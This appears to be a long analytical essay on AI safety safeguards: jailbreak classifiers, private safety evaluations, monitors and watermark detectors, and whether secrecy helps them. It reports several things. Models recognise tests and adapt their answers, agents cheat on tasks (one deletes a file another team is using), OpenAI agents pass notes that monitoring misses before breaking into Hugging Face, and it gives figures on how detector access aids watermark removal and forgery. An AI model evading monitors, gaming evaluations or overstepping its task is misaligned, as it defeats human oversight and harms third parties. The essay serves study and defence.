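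The first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic also challenged people to break the system in a bug bounty programme, which turned up one universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works on many harmful questions. But the classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

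The classifiers could also miss an attack whose harm was clear only from reading the request and the answer together, because one classifier read the request and another read the answer. Some of these attacks made the model much less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the model's score fell from 74% to as low as 32%. The loss varied a lot between attacks, however, and Anthropic expects attackers to find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

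For the second version, described in January 2026, Anthropic built a classifier that reads the request and answer together. This more than halved successful jailbreaks in tests with human attackers, but increased the computing power needed by 50%. Anthropic reduced that increase with its two-stage design. The first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that works on the numbers Claude computes internally as it writes. Because Claude computes those numbers anyway, the probe needs almost no extra computing power. For suspicious exchanges, the final decision combines the results of the probe and the larger classifier. The whole system adds about 1% to the computing power needed.

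In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to break it. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

Anthropic reports the first of those findings as a "detection rate" of 0.005 per thousand queries. The term is confusing here, since the figure is the number of vulnerabilities found divided by the number of attempts. The figure also depends heavily on who made the attempts. A few hundred by someone skilled and patient test a safeguard better than a hundred thousand half-hearted ones. Outsiders could roughly check the refusal rate, but at one refusal in 2,000, they would have to send 20,000 harmless queries to expect ten refusals, and their queries might not resemble ordinary traffic.

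*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the second version, describes the probes in enough detail for others to train similar ones, including the mathematical function the researchers used to score the probes' errors. Anthropic has not released the trained classifiers.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) makes the company's wider case for these safeguards. Anthropic shortened the report before publishing it, and the internal version has more on proprietary company information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that Anthropic was still refining. Of these, only the risk of helping attackers is a security reason for secrecy.

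### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Its partners were the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and the department's national laboratories. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written so that they could share it without revealing more highly classified information.

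Anthropic and NNSA tested the classifier with artificial prompts because Anthropic couldn't see NNSA's secrets and NNSA couldn't see Anthropic's users' conversations. Anthropic generated hundreds of these prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results, and NNSA confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels.

The classifier labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, which Anthropic took to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate discussions.

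The figures are weaker evidence for that than they seem. Because there were no false positives, every error was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed. Those misses made up 3.8% of all the prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones, so about 73% of the prompts must have been concerning. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of classifying all 80 correctly. Real traffic is overwhelmingly harmless, so an error rate that high would produce a very large number of false alarms.

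The classifier produced false positives once it was running. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic caught these errors with a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together. The classifier also flagged deliberately concerning prompts that Anthropic's own testers sent to Claude without knowing the classifier was running.

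When Anthropic announced the tool in August 2025, it was running on only part of Claude's traffic. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) called the amount limited, and Anthropic did not give the percentage. Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. The public received the test results and an account of how the partners worked, but not the list of warning signs or the classifier. An obvious security reason to keep the list private is that a weapons builder could use it to learn what to avoid saying.

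### Safeguards that other organisations can use

OpenAI went furthest, releasing the open model gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes (120b and 20b). OpenAI had first built an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it uses to check pictures and video as its models generate them. The open models handle only text. OpenAI writes the policies that Safety Reasoner applies, but users of the open models have to supply their own policy, definitions and thresholds, as OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains.

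The scores in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) allow a direct comparison:

| Test | Open model, 120b | Open model, 20b | Safety Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test, several policies at once | 46.3% | 43.6% | 52.2% |
| OpenAI's public moderation examples from 2022 | 82.9% | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot queries | 79.3% | 79.9% | 81.3% |

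The first row shows accuracy. The other two show F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items a tool catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

The internal test is strict, which helps explain the low accuracy of 52.2%. A model gets credit for an item only if it judges the item correctly under every policy. With five policies, a model that was right 88% of the time on each would get all five right about 53% of the time, assuming its errors were unrelated.

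The internal tool has a clear lead only on the internal test, which outsiders can't run. On the two public sets the differences are small, and the one on the 2022 examples isn't statistically significant. Anyone can run the open models on the 2022 examples, but OpenAI used its internal policies for its own run, so the conditions won't be quite the same. OpenAI also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can beat the open models. A company that downloads gpt-oss-safeguard therefore gets something close to Safety Reasoner on ordinary moderation, but not the full system that protects ChatGPT. *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) reports that some security experts said publishing the weights could also help attackers.

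On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It offers the classifier free through its API, but only to organisations it has vetted. Platforms already use hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have identified. Hash matching can't find new images, so platforms also need a classifier. OpenAI's tool gives a separate signal for whether an image may be AI-generated. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) helped OpenAI train and test the tool.

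Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images to find 100 abusive ones, the new one would flag about 520. Human reviewers would see far fewer innocent pictures, and each flag would be about twice as likely to be right.

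Three early partners also tested the classifier. At fal, an AI media platform, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. The video-making service invideo AI banned a user in one of every four flagged cases. SafetyKit, a content moderation firm, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. These results are encouraging, but they measure different things. The first is the share of high-confidence flags that were right, the second partly reflects invideo AI's own rules on bans, and only the third is a detection rate.

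OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document that describes a model's training, tests and limitations. Outside researchers Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) used it in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* to point out that the main signal caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If the test images resemble real ones, the tool would leave Black children less protected.

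Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the figures. Makers of other classifiers for this material don't publish model cards, so nobody can tell whether their tools perform better or worse. A model card is especially valuable here because possessing the images is a crime in most countries, which prevents most outside researchers from assembling a test set. A vetted organisation can count how many of the classifier's flags are correct, but it seldom learns about the images the classifier missed.

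Anthropic also runs a classifier for new abuse images and publishes how many reports it leads to. From January to June 2026, Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports, of which 2,018 came from the classifier. That count is good evidence that Anthropic uses the tool, but it doesn't show how many images the tool missed or wrongly flagged.

Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported that Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in November 2026. It serves businesses whose conversations Anthropic does not keep, and looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

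### Safeguards that were switched off

A safeguard works only on the traffic it covers. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers failed to run on contractors' conversations for eleven months because of a setting meant only for internal use. The setting turned off blocking and, as The Next Web reported, logging too, so reviewers received nothing that might have alerted them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had typed. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, which is reassuring if Claude Sonnet 5 picked out the right transcripts. Anthropic also concluded that it was more likely than it had thought to have similar gaps it didn't know about, and raised its estimate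 of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". Its earlier public assessment had been too favourable because nobody writing it had considered the contractors' platforms.

Developers also leave safeguards off on purpose. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, raised this at a Washington briefing in late September 2026. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported in October that Chan said models inside the labs had often not gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan thought this may have contributed to some recent incidents, but did not name one.

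The companies had already confirmed Chan's point in particular cases. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during a test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic likewise said that, during tests in which Claude models hacked three companies, it had not been running the monitoring and classifiers that protect its public models. These admissions don't establish how common the practice is.

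A developer can have a good reason to turn safeguards off in a test. If a classifier blocks every attempt at a cyberattack, the developer won't find out whether the model can carry one out. But with the safeguards off, the model needs some other barrier between it and the outside world, and in these cases the barriers failed. Chan also said that published safety tests may not have been representative of how the labs actually use their models.

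In November 2026, OpenAI described new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers the period from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that models have no internet connection during training, and that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

*Control Room* describes OpenAI's central system for emergency stops, which has the same name. OpenAI says the system connects to every job in which a model produces output on its research infrastructure, and can halt that output within 35 seconds. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if Control Room itself goes down. If it does cover every research job, it addresses the problem of safeguards that run on only some of the traffic.

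The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to intervene, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem. Noticing the problem was the difficulty in the Hugging Face case. The agents had been passing notes to one another for months before the break-in, and OpenAI's own report showed that its monitoring failed to flag what they were doing.

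## Safety evaluations whose tests are kept private

Developers use safety evaluations to decide how strong a model's safeguards need to be. They publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards that usually comes out with the model. But they often keep the test questions private.

### What a score leaves out

The Virology Capabilities Test measures practical laboratory knowledge. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. When the test's creators gave it to expert virologists, the experts averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties, even with internet access. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, scored 48%, which looks worrying compared with the experts' average.

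A developer could report very different numbers for the same model, depending on the scoring rule. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security firm's tests, gives a 2.9% chance that a single jailbreak attempt on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra will get help with biological weapons. If every attempt had that chance independently, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once.

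A low score may also reflect poor elicitation, which is the work of drawing out a model's abilities. The testers may have left the model's safeguards on, given it poor tools or stopped too early. METR (2026) reported that it had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and used five tasks, and it called the evaluation preliminary, so readers can allow for these limits.

Some evaluations directly measure how well people do without the model. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The difference between the groups' average scores is an estimate of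 how much Claude helped, but in a group of eight, one person who scores 40 points above the others raises the average by five points. The institute reviewed seven developers in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with such a trial.

Even a well-documented test stops being useful once models reach the top of its scale. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the model reached the top of the scale on many of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic still concluded that catastrophic risks were low, but it had to rely more on judgement.

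### Reasons for keeping the questions private

If a test's questions and answers are on the web, a developer may collect them with its other training data, and the next model may learn the answers. If a model can solve 40% of a test's questions without memorisation and has memorised the answers to a random 30% of all the questions, it will score 58%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason.

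Published answers can also spoil a test without entering the training data. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an AI agent solves a task with information the testers didn't mean it to have. For example, an agent with web access might look up the solution.

A model that has memorised a test's answers looks more dangerous than it is if the test measures dangerous abilities, and safer than it is if the test measures good behaviour. Keeping the test private reduces both errors, but a developer can still tune a model towards a private test that its own staff wrote. A developer can publish old questions once it has replaced them, so the risk of leaks doesn't justify permanent secrecy.

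The case for secrecy is stronger when the questions concern weapons. The virology test covers methods that could serve peaceful or harmful ends, and its questions cover important laboratory knowledge that is hard to find by searching the web. A published answer key would make that knowledge easy to find. Even without the answers, the questions could show a weapons builder which steps tend to go wrong. Publishing the number of questions, the scoring rule or the experts' average score would not create these dangers. The large AI companies already share the virology test through the Frontier Model Forum, so several organisations can use a sensitive test without publishing it.

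A third worry is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Anthropic's finding that this early 2026 model could often tell tests from real use, even when it didn't mention this. He agreed with Anthropic that this wasn't yet distorting the results much, but predicted that later models would get better at spotting tests and mention them less often.

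Evidence from later in 2026 fits his prediction. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported significant rates of test awareness, which the models did not always put into words. It also reported that awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in real use. Among the limitations in its August risk report, Anthropic listed the possibility that test awareness was more common than it believed. In December, the *AI safety* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI carried a report that OpenAI had found newer models increasingly detecting safety tests and adapting their answers.

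Keeping tests private does little to stop models from recognising that they are being tested. It prevents them from seeing the questions beforehand, but as Anthropic points out, models can often tell from artificial details that they are in a test. They can do this even with unpublished questions. Making tests more realistic would help more than keeping them secret.

### The biology verdict on Claude Opus 5.5

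Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, requires readers to take a lot on trust. Anthropic treats the model as having reached a level it calls CB-1 but not the higher level, CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, explains both levels. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A CB-2 model could do the work of experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

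In its summary, Anthropic supports the verdict on Opus 5.5 by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across the company's tests, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. Anthropic therefore released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The summary doesn't name the weaknesses or give any biology scores.

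The comparison is reliable only if the earlier verdict was right, and Anthropic had held that verdict "with some uncertainty". In June it had called its verdict on Mythos 5 much less clear than those on previous models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model that differs only modestly from one just below a threshold could be above it. And if each model is 15% more capable than the last, the fifth new one is about twice as capable as the original, even if no single step looked decisive.

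Anthropic's August risk report includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so the standard may also differ slightly between the June and September verdicts.

A reader therefore has reason to doubt the conclusion, but can't refute it without knowing how serious the weaknesses were. METR's evaluation doesn't resolve that doubt, because it covered the model's effect on AI research and was not meant to check Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

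OpenAI used a similar form for its verdict in the system card for *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, a model for life sciences research. The company reported that the model met its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability but fell below "Critical".

### Whether the tests would catch a sudden jump

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic published detailed results from an exercise with human participants. Participants used the model on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare-earth metals, and submitted reports for grading. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main findings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

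Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports made with Opus 5.5. Most participants (13 of 16 in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the other) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at supporting literature reviews and computational analysis, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

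The time savings look large, since finishing 15 eight-hour days of work in 16 hours would be 7.5 times as fast. The graders' estimate also rose by almost 80% in under two months, which a sceptic could reasonably call more than a modest improvement. But these figures are based on what graders and participants believed would have happened without Claude, and a comparison group working without it would give firmer evidence. The low feasibility scores support Anthropic's verdict, though readers can't regrade the reports to check whether a 3 was fair.

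Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but asked what higher score would have changed that verdict. If Anthropic has no such score in mind, it could defend the same verdict after a best score of 4 or 5. If it named one in advance, readers could check the verdict without seeing any of the reports.

He also doubted that this method would catch a step change before it happened, because he thought someone would eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses. The teams had serious operational problems, and Anthropic attributed at least some of them to its products and tools rather than to the model's abilities. Better software, or an expert who keeps only the model's good ideas, could therefore improve the results without any change to the model. A test before release measures what one group achieved with the tools it had, and someone may find a better way to use the model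 a month later.

The evaluation still has some value despite Mowshowitz's doubt, because a steady rise in the scores gives some warning. He also thought it unlikely that this model had crossed the threshold. But the evaluation is better evidence of what people can do with the model now than of what they will be able to do once they have learned to use it well.

### Tools that Anthropic released

Anthropic has been much more open with its tests of how models behave. It has used Petri, its open-source toolbox, in the alignment assessment of every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has also released Bloom, which examines a chosen behaviour in much more depth, and integrated it with the third version of Petri.

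Publication weakens Petri as a test less than it would weaken a virology exam, because Petri has no fixed answer key and users can keep producing new situations. A developer could still train a model to do well on the kinds of situation Petri tends to produce. Petri's approach is also hard to apply to biology, where someone has to establish the right answers in advance.

The third version is meant to make tests harder to recognise. An add-on called Dish runs them with the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and the surrounding software from real use. Developers have both for their own products, but outsiders may have to approximate them.

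Anthropic also uses Petri to compare Claude with competitors' models, and it hoped that handing Petri over to Meridian Labs would help the industry see the results as neutral and credible. But when Anthropic tests Claude, it still chooses which situations to use and which results to publish. Petri's results are credible mainly because other people can run it themselves. For example, they can test Fable 5, but only Anthropic's vetted partners can use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

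Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5's internal activity for these signs and ran experiments that suppressed the ones it found. A newer method, Natural Language Autoencoders (2026), compresses a model's internal activity into readable text, then rebuilds the activity from that text. A close match between the rebuilt activity and the original suggests that the text captured most of the information.

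The method requires access to the numbers a model computes internally. With working code, outsiders could apply it to models with public weights, but not to Claude, whose weights Anthropic keeps private. Releasing this kind of tool therefore gives outsiders much less than releasing Petri, which only requires sending a model messages and reading its answers.

### Reporting standards and independent testers

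Developers can also keep a test private while reporting much more about it. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed a reporting standard called STREAM, starting with chemical and biological tests. Under STREAM, developers should explain what a test measures and how that relates to a real threat, how they built and scored it, and how they drew out the model's abilities. They should also report the uncertainty in the results, give a human baseline or explain why there isn't one, and show how the results led to their conclusion.

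Developers could report almost all of this without publishing dangerous questions. A report along these lines on the Mythos 5.2 exercise would include the score that would have changed the verdict, which Mowshowitz asked about. But a standard can't expose a badly written question or a false figure. To find those, someone other than the developer has to run the test, perhaps inside secure hardware that keeps the questions hidden. Developers can also ignore the standard except where the law requires them to report the same information.

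In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a tracker that keeps its questions private, as developers do, but runs the same tests on competing companies' models and publishes every result. Readers can't tell from a single score whether a test is too easy, but they can compare different models' scores on it. On the biological weapons test, for example, jailbreaks worked on Google's Gemini 4 Neon about twice as often as on GPT-6.2 Astra (6.2% against 2.9%).

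Gray Swan also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

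A difference that large probably doesn't depend on a few odd scenarios, but small differences might. A model that cheated in 20% of runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would average 0.8%. A company planning to use the model for that kind of task would want to know this. The average also depends on what Gray Swan counts as cheating, and readers can't check how it judged borderline cases without seeing the runs.

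Independent testers can also repeat a test after a model's release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 expert-written biology prompts, ranging from harmless questions to topics SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. SecureBio runs them regularly because it found that the same model could respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most models' results were steady between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. The model's system card, even if accurate at launch, could not have included that change.

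## Whether secrecy makes a safety tool work better

The case for withholding a safety tool depends on three premises, all of which must be true: access to the tool helps people evade it, they couldn't evade it as easily without access, and the protection that secrecy preserves is worth more than the use and scrutiny it prevents.

The premises can hold for one part of a tool and not for another. A developer can publish how a watermark works and keep the key secret, or let the public query a detector without releasing its code.

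### Method, key, detector and thresholds

In 1883, the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. The reasons for this rule, known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs's principle, are practical. Many people have to know how a system works, so the method tends to leak, and replacing it is slow and expensive. Few people need the key, and its owner can change it quickly. Publishing the method also lets outsiders look for flaws before an enemy finds them.

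A safety tool has more parts than a cipher, and publishing each part has different effects.

| Part | What honest outsiders gain if it is public | What evaders gain |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A chance to find flaws and build their own version | Knowledge of general weaknesses |
| Key | The ability to run the check without asking anyone | The ability to forge the mark, and to remove it with few changes |
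| Detector, offered as a service | Answers about particular texts | A way to learn whether an attempt has worked |
| Thresholds | A way to judge what a flag means | Usually little, but more if the tool flags silently |

Knowing that a watermark detector flags scores above 233 is useless without the key needed to compute a score. But if Anthropic published exactly how many high-risk flags in a day bring an account to its safety team's attention, an abuser could try to stay just below that number, so this threshold is worth hiding.

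Google's text watermark follows Kerckhoffs's principle closely. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in full, including the tournament that picks each word and the formula for scoring a text. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), which announced the code, recommends a key of 20 to 30 random numbers. Google tells developers to store that configuration privately, because otherwise other people could easily copy their watermark. Publishing the method let Anthropic build Claude's watermark from one that others had already examined, without giving anyone Gemini's key.

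The principle works less well for watermarks than for ciphers because a student who wants to hide their use of AI only has to garble the watermark, whereas an enemy who garbles a coded message still can't read it. Keeping the key secret doesn't prevent this. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that edits and paraphrasing weaken the mark, and Hugging Face says the tool isn't built to stop motivated adversaries directly.

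A leaked watermark key is also harder to replace than a leaked password. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, says a replacement detector must still recognise content marked earlier. After a leak, the developer would have to either keep accepting a key that forgers also hold or stop recognising text already marked with it.

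In an ordinary watermark, the same key creates the mark and checks for it. A developer that publishes a detector people can run on their own computers therefore also gives them the key they need to forge the mark. Offering the detector through a website avoids this, because the key stays on the developer's server and users see only the results. The case for withholding a web-based detector depends on how much those results help people evade detection.

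### How much access to a detector helps

*No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) warned that if a public detection service returns a confidence score, people could use it both to remove watermarks and to forge them by adding them to text the model didn't write. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this danger depends on what the service reveals.

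The team at Meta had a small open model answer 1,000 everyday questions, with watermarks that included a two-key version of the 2022 scheme. They set the detector's false positive rate at 0.1%. They then tried to remove the mark with no access to the detector, with a yes-or-no verdict, and with a score for every token. For forgery, they started from answers written by people. These are the success rates for the two-key watermark:

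| Attempt | No access | Yes-or-no verdict | Score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the mark by rewording the whole text | 82% | 93% | 99.5% |
| Remove it by changing about a tenth of the text | 7% | 8% | 98% |
| Forge the mark by rewording the whole text | 0.1% | 0.3% | 6% |
| Forge it by changing about a tenth of the text | 0.1% | 0.1% | 48% |

Token scores are dangerous. Milis and colleagues found that light editing, which was a poor way to remove the mark without the scores, almost always removed it with them. They also used the scores to forge the mark on almost half the human texts. They conclude that a developer shouldn't release a fully transparent detector. They found that a detector reporting one overall probability for the text is about as exploitable as one that reports token scores.

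A yes-or-no verdict reveals much less. The success rate for forgery stayed close to zero, and light editing hardly became more effective. Rewording succeeded more often and changed the text about 15% less across the four watermarks compared, because attackers could see from the verdict when they had changed the text enough.

Access helps people evade a watermark, but most of them don't need it. Rewording by a small model beat the detector 82% of the time without access. Translating the text, swapping in synonyms, or switching to a chatbot that doesn't watermark its output also requires no access.

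On these figures, if 100 people reword a marked text, withholding a yes-or-no detector stops about 11 who would otherwise have succeeded. It also prevents anyone outside the approved group from checking unedited text, where watermarks work best. That looks like a poor trade unless those 11 are much more dangerous than the 82 who succeed anyway.

Milis and colleagues tested their own copies of watermarks on open models, so a commercial system could behave differently. Meta also has an interest in the result, since its own watermark has the two-key design that the paper recommends for public detection. But the comparison between access and no access doesn't depend on that design, and only a large error would overturn the finding that rewording is easy.

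Developers can also limit how many checks one person may run, since anyone using the tool's verdicts to evade it needs a new check for each attempt. The European Commission's code rules out such limits for regulators, the media, independent researchers and educational institutions, among others. A developer that wanted to slow down evaders would have to limit the general public and trust these groups not to misuse their access.

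### Forgery

Secrecy protects a watermark better against forgery than against removal. Without access to a detector, the Meta team almost never managed to put the watermark into human writing. Someone who could do so might frame an honest student or attribute a defamatory article to an AI company.

However, attackers can forge a watermark without a detector. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes earlier research in which attackers learned a watermark's pattern by repeatedly querying the marked model. How well this works depends heavily on the watermark's design. Milis and colleagues found that the method could forge most texts when the watermark used the two preceding tokens to choose the next one, but at most 3% when it used three.

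An easier way to forge marked text is to edit text that already carries the mark. Pang and colleagues made marked passages false by changing a few words. The detector still identified about 94% of them as marked, and when the researchers read 100 of the altered passages, they judged 92 both fluent and wrong. A positive result can therefore be right about most of a passage without showing who wrote the sentence that caused the complaint.

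Making a watermark more robust makes forgery easier, because a mark that survives a student's edits also survives a forger's. Puccetti finds the same conflict across the field, with no single technique that resists both removal and forgery. Keeping the detector secret doesn't resolve this conflict, because a forger doesn't need the detector.

### Watermarks that anyone can check

A digital signature is a number that a signer computes for one exact document using a private key. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, but they can't use that key to forge a new one. If a language model could hide a signature in its choice of words, its developer could publish the whole detector and keep only the private key secret.

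Researchers have built such watermarks. In one scheme that Puccetti describes, the model generates a piece of text, tests whether it encodes the right part of the signature, and tries again if it doesn't. The detector contains no secrets. Another design uses separate neural networks to create and detect the mark, so the developer can publish the one that detects it without revealing the one that creates it.

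The signature approach is fragile because a signature is supposed to fail when the document changes. According to Milis and colleagues, some versions work only if an unbroken stretch of the original text survives. If that stretch is 100 tokens long and someone changes one token in twenty at random, the chance that any particular stretch survives is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Other versions are impractical for predictable text, where the model has too few choices in which to hide the signature. Milis and colleagues know of no cryptographic scheme that is robust, fast and publicly checkable at once.

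An alternative is for the developer to publish one of two ordinary watermark keys and keep the other secret. Someone who uses the public detector to guide their edits can see only the public half of the signal. If they remove or forge that half, the two halves fall out of balance, and the developer can test for this because it can see both.

The test caught most forgeries when forgers did not take it into account. A forger who knew about the test and had token scores from the public detector got up to 45% of forgeries past both of the developer's checks. Nearly all of this forger's attempts fooled the public detector, including those the developer would have caught. The private key therefore protects the developer in a dispute more than it protects a newspaper that runs only the public check. A public detector that returned only a yes or a no would protect both, because that answer alone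 barely helped forgers.

### The dispute over gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI withheld its text watermark but published the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety classifier. People who have the weights can do more than query the classifier. They can study how it works and test unlimited attempts to evade it on their own computers, where no developer can notice and close their accounts.

David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, told Nolan that the release would make it easier to develop ways around gpt-oss-safeguard "and other similar safeguards". The claim about other safeguards is more serious because a weakness in the free classifier might also exist in the private one that protects ChatGPT. Researchers have found that attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones. None of the experts Nolan quotes gives a figure for how often attacks on this classifier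 do.

Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepted that there might be "short-term pain", but expected shared defences to become very hard to get around in the long term. He added that OpenAI has other safeguards, including staff who look for weaknesses, and that small businesses may be unable to train their own classifier. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that determined attackers would succeed anyway. His group had accidentally found a method that bypassed the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. He considered open tools useful against less determined people.

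Trager's argument resembles the one about rewording, but it doesn't apply equally to every safeguard. He made it in November 2025, two months before Anthropic reported that its testers had found no universal jailbreak for its newer weapons classifiers. If attackers without access usually fail, publishing the weights could remove a lot of protection. Secrecy is therefore easier to justify for classifiers that guard against biological weapons than for a tool that screens rude messages to a shop's chatbot, and one successful attack on the weapons classifiers could also do far more harm.

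Critics also worried that businesses would install gpt-oss-safeguard and believe they were safe. The risk is real, but secrecy doesn't reduce it. Customers who rely on a hidden classifier can be just as overconfident, and they have less chance of discovering their mistake. A business can test the open model on its own examples, and OpenAI has published accuracy figures for it.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, objected that widespread adoption of OpenAI's standards could make one company's view of safety the norm. Users write their own policies, which lessens this worry, but OpenAI's training still affects how the model interprets those policies.

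The scrutiny Mavroudis argues for doesn't always require publication. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

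These cases support gated access over complete secrecy. A few outsiders found flaws that the developers' own staff had missed, and the developers didn't have to show those flaws to everyone else. Charnock and colleagues similarly recommend giving general summaries to the public and sensitive details to trusted reviewers. They add that information about how a developer trains a model to behave seldom reveals a specific weakness, while details of a particular monitor or classifier might.

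But a few weeks of testing by approved experts can't fully replace release. It doesn't give a small company a classifier to use, and it relies on the developer to choose capable testers and let them look in the right places. The case for publishing the weights is stronger for ordinary content moderation, where a bypass does limited damage and many companies need help.

### Harm from honest use

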